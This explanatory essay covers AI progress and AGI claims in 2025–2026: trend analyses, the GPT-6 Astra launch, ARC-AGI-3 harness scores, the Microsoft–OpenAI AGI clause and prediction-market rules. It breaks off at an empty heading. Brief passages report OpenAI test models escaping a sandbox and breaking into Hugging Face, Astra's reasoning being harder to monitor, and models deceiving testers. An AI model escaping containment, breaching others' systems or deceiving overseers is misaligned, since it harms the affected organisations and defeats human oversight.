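For a few months in early 2026, AI progress seemed to have broken from its earlier trend. On January 14, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of half that. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". About two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. Its gain on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index amounted to six months of progress in two months.

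In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the jump, the first being that it was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up. Outside estimates put Mythos close to the trend on Epoch AI's index, which also covers OpenAI and Google. A commenter pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, converted to different scales. Mythos could therefore be a leap for Anthropic while staying close to the industry trend.

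The second possible explanation was a larger training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. A company that scales up this much at once gets future progress early, but it cannot keep growing at that rate, so progress should return to its old pace. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had looked for the effects of several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, and found no very large jumps. A bigger run may therefore be only part of the explanation.

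Todd's third explanation was that models were learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors. A model that can plan and correct itself for several weeks might also manage several months, and the horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. One reader replied that a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting weeks does not automatically become a senior one who can direct a project for years. This is a good objection because long projects need different skills as well as more reliable steps.

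The last possibility was that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, as in the research feedback loop. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, he calculated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain a tripling of the pace. He thought the fluke and the large training run were the most plausible explanations but did not rule out the others.

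A single large training run would produce a jump followed by a return to the old pace, whereas AI-assisted research would keep progress faster. By November, enough newer models existed to compare these explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that replotted Anthropic's index, found that the data fit a substantial jump with Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Both results suggest that the large training run is not the whole explanation. But they rest on few models, and dprkay chose which models to include when drawing some of the lines.

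The industry as a whole shows less of a break. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and Astra reached about 40 hours, a working week, in September 2026. That is almost three doublings in a little over nine months, or one every 97 days. The trend since 2024 had already implied a doubling every 89 to 109 days. Extending that trend would have predicted Astra's horizon very closely, though the match may be partly luck because METR measured the two models with different sets of tasks.

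## Product launches that were taken for AGI

Most people learn about AI progress from product launches rather than from trend lines, and a launch can cause a sensation for reasons that have little to do with how good the model is.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, and developers had been able to buy access to closely related models for months. For most people, the new part was a free web page where they could talk to the model. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that the site had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

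ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's staff too, because they already had a better model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. After using it, he and his colleagues saw only the flaws in GPT-3.5 and could not imagine anyone wanting it. OpenAI had to pay the roughly 200 people who tried the chatbot before launch. The company meant ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" that would get its servers ready for GPT-4, but every system broke under the demand, and the login page was a major bottleneck.

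GPT-4 existed by August 2022, but the public excitement began that November, when ChatGPT launched with an older model. The public got GPT-4 in March 2023. Anyone who dated the advance by the excitement would have been three months late and would have credited the wrong model. The excitement still led Google's management to declare a "code red" within weeks, and other companies hurried to release chatbots.

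### Claims about GPT-4, o1 and o3

Few people called ChatGPT AGI at first, but several of OpenAI's later models prompted the claim. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI. On a test that Hendrycks and colleagues later devised, GPT-4 got about a quarter of the score that would count as AGI.

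In December 2024, Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the company had already achieved AGI and that its reasoning model o1 made this even clearer. He meant that the model was better than most people at most tasks, though not better than everyone at everything. The next month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and that the hype on X was out of control.

OpenAI announced o3, which scored 87.5 percent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles using a great deal of computing power. Chollet said that it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. When o3 went on sale on April 16, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that it was AGI and that he knew it when he saw it. The version on sale scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released the month before.

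Claims that these models were AGI lost support because each model soon looked poor beside its successor and new tests revealed tasks it could not do. Nobody showed that o1 fell short of Kazemi's standard, which resembles the one Chen and colleagues defended in 2026. An AGI that seems obsolete within a year fits the normal pattern of product releases better than it fits a single historic moment.

### Iterative deployment

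OpenAI's policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a series of increasingly capable models and learn from how people use them. It was more hesitant in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. In a March 2025 statement on safety, the company explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

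The policy follows from that belief. If AGI came all at once, a company could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to deserve, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If AGI comes gradually, the company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Brockman described the same change of mind to Stratechery, saying that OpenAI had once imagined a point in time that everybody would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all."

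ChatGPT is good evidence for one part of the argument, that some facts about a model emerge only after release. Two hundred paid testers gave OpenAI little idea of what millions of people would do with the product. Mistakes also do less harm while models are weak, and governments, schools and employers get time to adjust.

But people can adjust only to what a company releases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about half a year before the public did, and during that time everyone else was preparing for an older model. Releases also push competitors to move faster, as Google's reaction to ChatGPT showed. A company that earns its money from releases is not a neutral judge of whether they are good for society.

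A more serious objection is that some dangers appear before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Customers' experience with earlier products did not prevent this. Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. OpenAI had relied partly on reading its models' written reasoning to check their behavior, but it admitted that Astra was harder to monitor this way. The policy is sensible if each new model resembles the last closely enough, but people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly dispute that it will.

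### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company had delayed the release for more safety testing after finding that the model's hacking skills could reach the "critical" level of its safety rules. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the rating.

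OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. A week later, OpenAI was advertising Astra to businesses as available in ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex and its developer API. If Astra was AGI, it had no single release date, and most customers never had access to all of its abilities.

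In other respects it was an ordinary product launch. Astra's main new skill was computer use, which means using programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. In a demonstration video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said Astra could lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) gives the price as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their own leading models in the same week.

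Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that people might look back in a few years and date its creation to about this time, perhaps to this model. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

But Brockman would not formally declare AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was doing so, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in the company's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), citing The New Stack, quotes him calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had recently been blunter, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. OpenAI could thus get publicity without committing to a testable definition.

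Siegler objected that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and that the announcement wrongly suggested the world would change overnight. He thought it was far more important that earlier OpenAI models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, which could be an early sign of a research feedback loop.

### Huang's declaration and the replies

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not share Brockman's reservations and wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. He also promised that 400,000 more were coming. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and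 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had said, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) pointed out that the term has no agreed definition. According to TechSpot, Huang thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia, and later told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone. If AGI had arrived in March, it could not have arrived with Astra in September unless Huang had changed his definition, and he gave none for the September claim.

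Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and he asked whether Huang might have a financial incentive because he sells the chips. But Marcus (2026) called the model itself a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on launch day. He was delighted that it wrote down compact symbolic models of unfamiliar situations, an approach he had recommended for almost a decade. He did not know how robust this skill was and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not skeptics, so the first opinions would be too positive.

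Other researchers objected to the claim or to the concept of AGI itself. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition is stable enough for anyone to judge whether Astra is AGI. If so, critics can't show that Astra is not AGI either.

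Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, but disagreed with his leaving the term undefined. It accused the critics of raising the standard for AGI toward superintelligence. Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition of AGI, but now pointed to a much harder list of tasks.

People who used Astra in their own work disagreed about how large a step it was. 硅谷101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, a Chinese discussion program from October, brought together three of them. Zhu Zheqing, who runs the AI company Pokee.ai, found Astra steadier on long tasks but not astonishing, and it still made things up when he left it running overnight. He thought the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 had been much bigger for programming. Wang Sheng, who applies AI to biomedicine at the University of Washington, considered Astra a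 major step. His group had moved its work from Claude to Astra because Astra could operate old, awkward laboratory software and handle jobs lasting 8 to 24 hours.

The third guest, Xu Huazhe, who works on robots at Tsinghua University, was struck by how Astra adapted. When a robot arm it controlled hit a table, Astra reasoned that the table was high and that it should lift the arm further. When his team gave it a flower with a split stem, it pinched the stem together before putting the flower in the vase. OpenAI's launch announcement had not mentioned robots. The size of the advance appears to depend on the job, so competent people can honestly disagree about whether a launch was a breakthrough.

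### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared what was known about Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold.

The older proposals are very different from modern benchmarks. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Robot Student Test requires it to earn a university degree, and Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs people are paid for. To pass the Lovelace Test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. For the Lovelace Test and Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed parts of general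 intelligence.

The available scores were uneven. Astra got almost everything right on the hardest part of FrontierMath, but scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 57.2 percent, with tools, on the exam-style questions of Humanity's Last Exam; and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. These results were among the best in the world, but the AutomationBench score was awkward for OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. TechRepublic also noticed that OpenAI's launch materials, which included many other scores, left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of such work.

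The AGI Society also included ten tasks from a bet. Marcus and Brundage announced the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
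| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The rules let a company adapt its AI to a task but not use ten completely separate systems. Even if nobody has attempted a task, the judges can ask whether it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

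Marcus said on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Some of Astra's results come close. It played the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do, but those are small puzzles, and the bet requires skill at almost any video game. It also converted the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could verify, but the bet requires success with all twenty of twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI's internal model discovered the proof, which might also help Brundage because the bet allows more than one system.

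Forrester's complaint about the list is partly right. Only six tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that does eight must do at least two of the four that hardly anyone can. One could be translating proofs, which takes patience more than genius, but the other would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of the highest rank. Most people would fail that test, as they would most of the others. Passing it would be good evidence of AGI, but a system could fail and still match an educated adult.

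### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the model's reasoning

The most quoted number from the launch was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who finished.

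A game can take hundreds of moves, and the testing software, or harness, sends the model repeated requests during play. In the standard setup, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write between requests. In the other setup, OpenAI's software also kept the model's hidden reasoning and compressed the conversation when it grew too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

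| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The headlines compared the best score in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. With its reasoning kept, Astra also used about half as many tokens and finished 3.7 times as fast on the games it solved in both setups, because it did not have to work the same things out again. The score rose by more than 60 points even with the effort set to "none", so keeping the rest of the conversation probably helped as well.

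With its reasoning kept and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way for longer. It called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, though not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The advance also looks smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Astra was only about two weeks ahead of the earlier trend.

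In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits OpenAI's software with the higher score. That is a fair explanation of the difference between the columns, since the model was the same in both. But according to ARC Prize, the software only preserved and compressed what Astra had already worked out, and did not explain the games. People also keep their thoughts between moves, so in this respect the second setup is closer to how the human players were tested. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone, and it now publishes both scores.

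Other developers got even larger gains from software. Strands Agents reported that its open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. Nvidia had recently reached 100 percent with the same model by adding its own memory and tools. Astra was 32 points ahead of Opus 5 in the standard setup, but the gap almost disappeared when both models ran with good software.

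This strongly supports a view Kilpatrick has adopted since his 2024 prediction, that AGI will be a product more than a model. If AGI were defined as a score of at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, neither Astra nor Opus 5 would qualify with notes alone, but both would with better software. Opus 5 would have become AGI on the day somebody finished writing a harness for it, without new training and perhaps without an announcement.

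Brockman drew the line between models and products differently. He told Stratechery that model and product releases blur together, but that Astra was "first and foremost a model release". For two years, developers had written software to connect AI to each program it needed to use. A model that can operate any program through the screen does not need most of those connectors, so the model now provides an ability that used to come from the product. On memory, Brockman's view was close to Kilpatrick's. He considered it a detail whether a system remembers through its weights or through written notes, and he was amazed at how far simple notes had taken AI.

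The two views are compatible if software makes up for a model's weaknesses until a later model no longer has them. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a forecaster who asks when "a model" will pass some test needs to say what software the model may use. Because Astra and Opus 5 are both very capable, it remains unclear how good a model must be before a harness can help it this much.

### Kilpatrick's prediction against the record

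Kilpatrick predicted in 2024 that AGI would look a lot like a product release. Astra's launch did, with a demonstration video, a price list and a waiting period for ordinary customers. He also expected many iterations. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, other versions followed before Astra, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that OpenAI then abandoned that release over safety concerns, so the series was less regular than the version numbers suggest.

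His forecast that similar products would soon follow has held up well. Three competitors updated their best models in the week of the launch, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored just two points below Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The products differed more in particular fields such as mathematics, where Astra led, and a customer who needed strong mathematics would not have regarded the rival products as equivalent.

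After three months, it is harder to judge whether AGI was less of an inflection point than people once expected. Siegler was right that daily life would not change on September 3. But the outcome was not quite the undramatic one Kilpatrick had in mind. The maker considers its product too dangerous to release in full, and its chief scientist followed the launch with a call for slowdowns.

He also thought that a straight shot to superintelligence was becoming more likely. No company has yet released a superintelligence without selling lesser systems first. But in September OpenAI had a stronger model than Astra and used it to solve a famous problem before offering it to anyone, which is a small step toward a straight shot.

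These events confirm Kilpatrick's forecast only if Astra, or something like it, is AGI. OpenAI was already releasing its best models as products in 2024, so it was fairly safe to predict that it would release the next ones the same way. Someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly can accept every fact about the launch and reply that AGI has not arrived yet. The dispute over whether Astra is AGI slightly supports that reply, because on this older view AGI's arrival would be obvious to everyone.

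## A contract and betting markets that needed a yes or no on AGI

People can disagree about whether Astra is AGI without settling the question, but for years Microsoft and OpenAI needed a yes or no on AGI because much of their contract depended on it. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, also need an answer because the market has to pay one side.

### The original clause and the $100 billion test

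When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this wording and its later versions through OpenAI's own announcements. The word "pre-AGI" was important because, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, Microsoft's licenses and commercial terms did not cover AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached it.

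If OpenAI's board had declared in 2024 that a new model was AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models but would have had no right to the new one or to anything better that followed. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, and Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* called the clause OpenAI's "escape hatch".

Once OpenAI had a valuable enough model, it would benefit from a loose definition of "AGI", while Microsoft would benefit from a strict one. Siegler considered the board's power a huge conflict of interest, even though the board had to consult Microsoft. But OpenAI also had a reason to wait, because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft was less able to protect itself. The Decoder reported that the contract barred it from pursuing AGI on its own before 2030, a restriction the companies lifted when they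 renegotiated in 2025.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI more concretely. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under this definition, a system that could only sell advertising might count as AGI if it could generate enough profit.

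The profit test protected Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer leave the deal by pointing to a clever model. But the two companies could still disagree about whether OpenAI had passed the test, because it referred to the ability to earn profits, not to profits already earned. Suppose that by 2028 OpenAI had made $10 billion and predicted another $90 billion from its existing models by 2033. OpenAI could have claimed to have AGI, Microsoft could have called the prediction too optimistic, and they might not have known who was right until 2033.

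### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies rewrote the deal when OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing thresholds far larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

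Microsoft therefore no longer risked losing all access to the technology, but a verified declaration would still have ended its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put at roughly 20 percent. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended, unless they had already expired after 2030. Those rights covered models meant only for research or internal use, so a declaration could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's unreleased work.

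Billions of dollars a year could depend on the panel. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, Microsoft's 20 percent revenue share would be $10 billion, which a declaration would have let OpenAI keep. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of that money as a shareholder, but by a rough calculation it would still have been more than $7 billion a year worse off.

The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end those payments just by declaring AGI. Under the published terms, however, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. It could reject a premature claim, but it could not announce AGI if OpenAI chose not to. Transformer noted that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Siegler asked who was on it and how its members could define something that the companies could not.

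On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. This reassurance came just after OpenAI had agreed to a large partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The passage in Willison's history confirms that the contract defined AGI, but doesn't show whether the definition was still the $100 billion test.

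### How the clause ended

Two months later, the clause was gone. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) on April 27 doesn't mention AGI. It says OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and so did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

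The new terms gave OpenAI much of what a verified declaration would have given it six months earlier:

| What Microsoft had | After verified AGI, under the October 2025 terms | Under the April 2026 terms, with or without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, no longer exclusive | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's developer API | Ends | Ends |
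| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends | Through 2030, up to a cap |

Only the revenue share differs. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early, and Microsoft gave up the chance to be paid for longer if AGI came late or the panel never agreed it had. OpenAI got other things in return, including the cap and the freedom to sell all its products on any cloud, so the trade isn't good evidence that OpenAI expected no panel to verify AGI for years. Microsoft also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. According to Foley, Microsoft was mostly approving what OpenAI was already doing with Amazon and Google. Her colleague David Berry pointed out that Microsoft was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI by working with Anthropic.

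The new terms also removed the financial reasons to fight over the word. OpenAI can call a model AGI for publicity, or avoid the word, without changing what it owes, and Microsoft has no payments to protect by disagreeing. When Astra came out in September, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without lawyers having to decide what he meant. The two companies might have kept the clause if AGI had been easy to recognize. But they found it hard to define and had billions of dollars at stake, so they replaced it with calendar dates and a sum of money.

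### What the betting markets ask

On a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12 percent. Whether the share pays depends on written rules called resolution criteria. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest such markets, avoid defining AGI by asking whether a company will announce it.

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's rules. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?* give the rules for two similar Kalshi questions, but neither dates its prices.

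| Question | What has to happen | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" | 12% by the end of 2026 (on June 3, 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | A company must "explicitly state" that it has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |

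Polymarket's price is from three months before Astra's launch, and Kalshi's could be from before or after it, so they don't show how traders interpreted Brockman's remarks. Both prices are also rough estimates. People had traded only about $78,000 on Polymarket's question by June, and a single confident trader can move a market that small.

Kalshi's title for its OpenAI contract is misleading. The exchange registered the contract with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission in January 2024 as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", according to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), but the title shown to traders is about when OpenAI will achieve AGI. Someone seeing 44 percent under that title could easily mistake it for a forecast about the technology.

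The exchanges have read such rules strictly in earlier versions of these bets. Kalshi settled its 2024 and 2025 contracts as No, according to Octagon AI. Polymarket's question for 2025 had the same wording as its current one, and late trades listed in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* valued a Yes share at a tenth of a cent. The OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi had claimed AGI in December 2024, and Altman said a year later that it "kinda went whooshing by". Kalshi did not settle as Yes on either remark, although Altman is certainly an official representative.

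### Brockman's words under each rule

Brockman came closer, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler records, and that he personally thought "we're there". On whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model," and left users to decide whether it met the definition, according to Axios. He did not say yes when asked directly whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI.

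Under Polymarket's rule, Brockman counts as an official representative, and he was speaking at a company briefing. But he gave a personal opinion, and the rule requires an announcement that OpenAI has created an AGI. The rule also allows "a consensus of credible reporting" to help decide the outcome, and the reporting was divided. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presented his words as a claim of arrival. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company itself considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI. ClearMarket had given the question a C for clarity months earlier, partly because the rule names more than one kind of source and doesn't specify which takes precedence if they conflict.

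Kalshi's rule about OpenAI is shorter and depends only on what OpenAI announces, so the headlines don't support a Yes. "We're there" is close to "we have attained AGI", but the word "personally" makes it hard to treat the remark as the company's position. The any-company rule is the clearest of the three because it excludes descriptions such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" unless the company also says outright that it has achieved AGI. The phrase "the AGI era" is similarly vague.

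Brockman's remarks therefore favor No under all three rules, though Polymarket's rule is the most open to argument. Polymarket's 2026 questions would still resolve to Yes if OpenAI plainly said by December 31, 2026 that it had achieved AGI, even if Astra had not changed since September.

Jensen Huang didn't say that Nvidia had achieved AGI when he posted in September that "AGI has arrived," and the "we" in his March remark, "I think we've achieved AGI," could have meant his company or the whole industry. A judge applying the any-company rule would have to decide which he meant, and whether an opinion that begins with "I think" is an official announcement.

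Disputes like these are common on prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a question on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The answer would count as Yes if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, and the essay raises the question of whether half an hour in a stuck elevator would qualify. Thousands of markets have to be settled every month, so some are bound to depend on a case that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

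### Forecasting a statement or an ability

A trader can correctly predict whether OpenAI will announce AGI and still be wrong about what its systems can do. The company might announce AGI early to attract investors or customers, and a bet on Yes would win even though AGI didn't exist. It might also have a system that meets a demanding definition of AGI but not announce it, because it wants to avoid regulators or keep the system for its own research. A bet on Yes would then lose.

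Prices suggest that traders distinguish between a company announcing AGI and AGI arriving. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11 to 15 percent. At the time, users of Manifold thought AGI was as likely to come after 2036 as before. Even odds over roughly ten years would mean an average chance of about 7 percent a year, for all companies together. The estimate for an announcement by OpenAI alone was about twice that. The comparison is loose, since the traders were different people and Manifold's were betting play money, but the gap is what one would expect if companies are likely to claim AGI before most forecasters think they have it.

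The outcome is also unusually easy for one company to control, since OpenAI can settle a bet on its own announcement with a single sentence. The sums on Polymarket are far too small to tempt a company of its size, though they might tempt an employee who had read a draft press release. Kalshi bars people with inside information from its any-company question, which makes the bet fairer but excludes those who know most about what a company plans to say.

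Defenders of these markets can reply that anyone can check an announcement. To settle a bet on whether AGI exists, judges would need a definition and tests that both sides accept, and Microsoft and OpenAI never showed the public that they had either. In announcement markets, the argument over Astra is only about a few recorded sentences. Announcements themselves also affect share prices and governments, so an investor may reasonably care more about the statement than about the system.

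This is a good defense of the bets, but a weaker reason to quote their prices as AGI forecasts. The bets are easy to check because they don't depend on what the system can do. A market that pays on the announcement would pay the same whatever Astra scored on GDPval, the benchmark TechRepublic found missing from OpenAI's launch materials.

Kalshi's any-company rule is worded more strictly than Polymarket's, which leaves less to argue about but also makes it easier for a company to stop just short of meeting it. Brockman made headlines around the world with "Welcome to the AGI era" without saying anything that would clearly have counted.

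## Unreleased models and AI-run research inside the companies

A company that doesn't want to announce AGI can also keep the system to itself. Kilpatrick's prediction assumes AGI will reach the public as a product, perhaps after some months of testing, as GPT-4 did. But a model can prove theorems, find flaws in software and help build its successor even if its maker never sells it.

### Why a company would hold a model back

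Safety is an obvious reason not to release a model that deceives its testers or breaks into computer systems, since it could do the same once millions of customers are using it. But staff may go on using the model inside the company, and holding it back doesn't protect anyone from what it does there. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. METR had warned in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing before release is therefore inadequate for managing the risk.

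Security is another reason to keep a model unreleased, because once it is on sale, rivals can train their own models on its answers and criminals can look for ways around its safeguards. But spies could still steal an unreleased model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that if an American company soon trains a system that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

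The other reasons are commercial. A very large model may cost more to run than most customers would pay, and chips used to serve customers can't be used for experiments. A company may also want to use its best model for a few months before competitors can study it. But companies need revenue to pay for their chips, and a competitor's launch pressures them to respond with their own.

### Sutskever's plan

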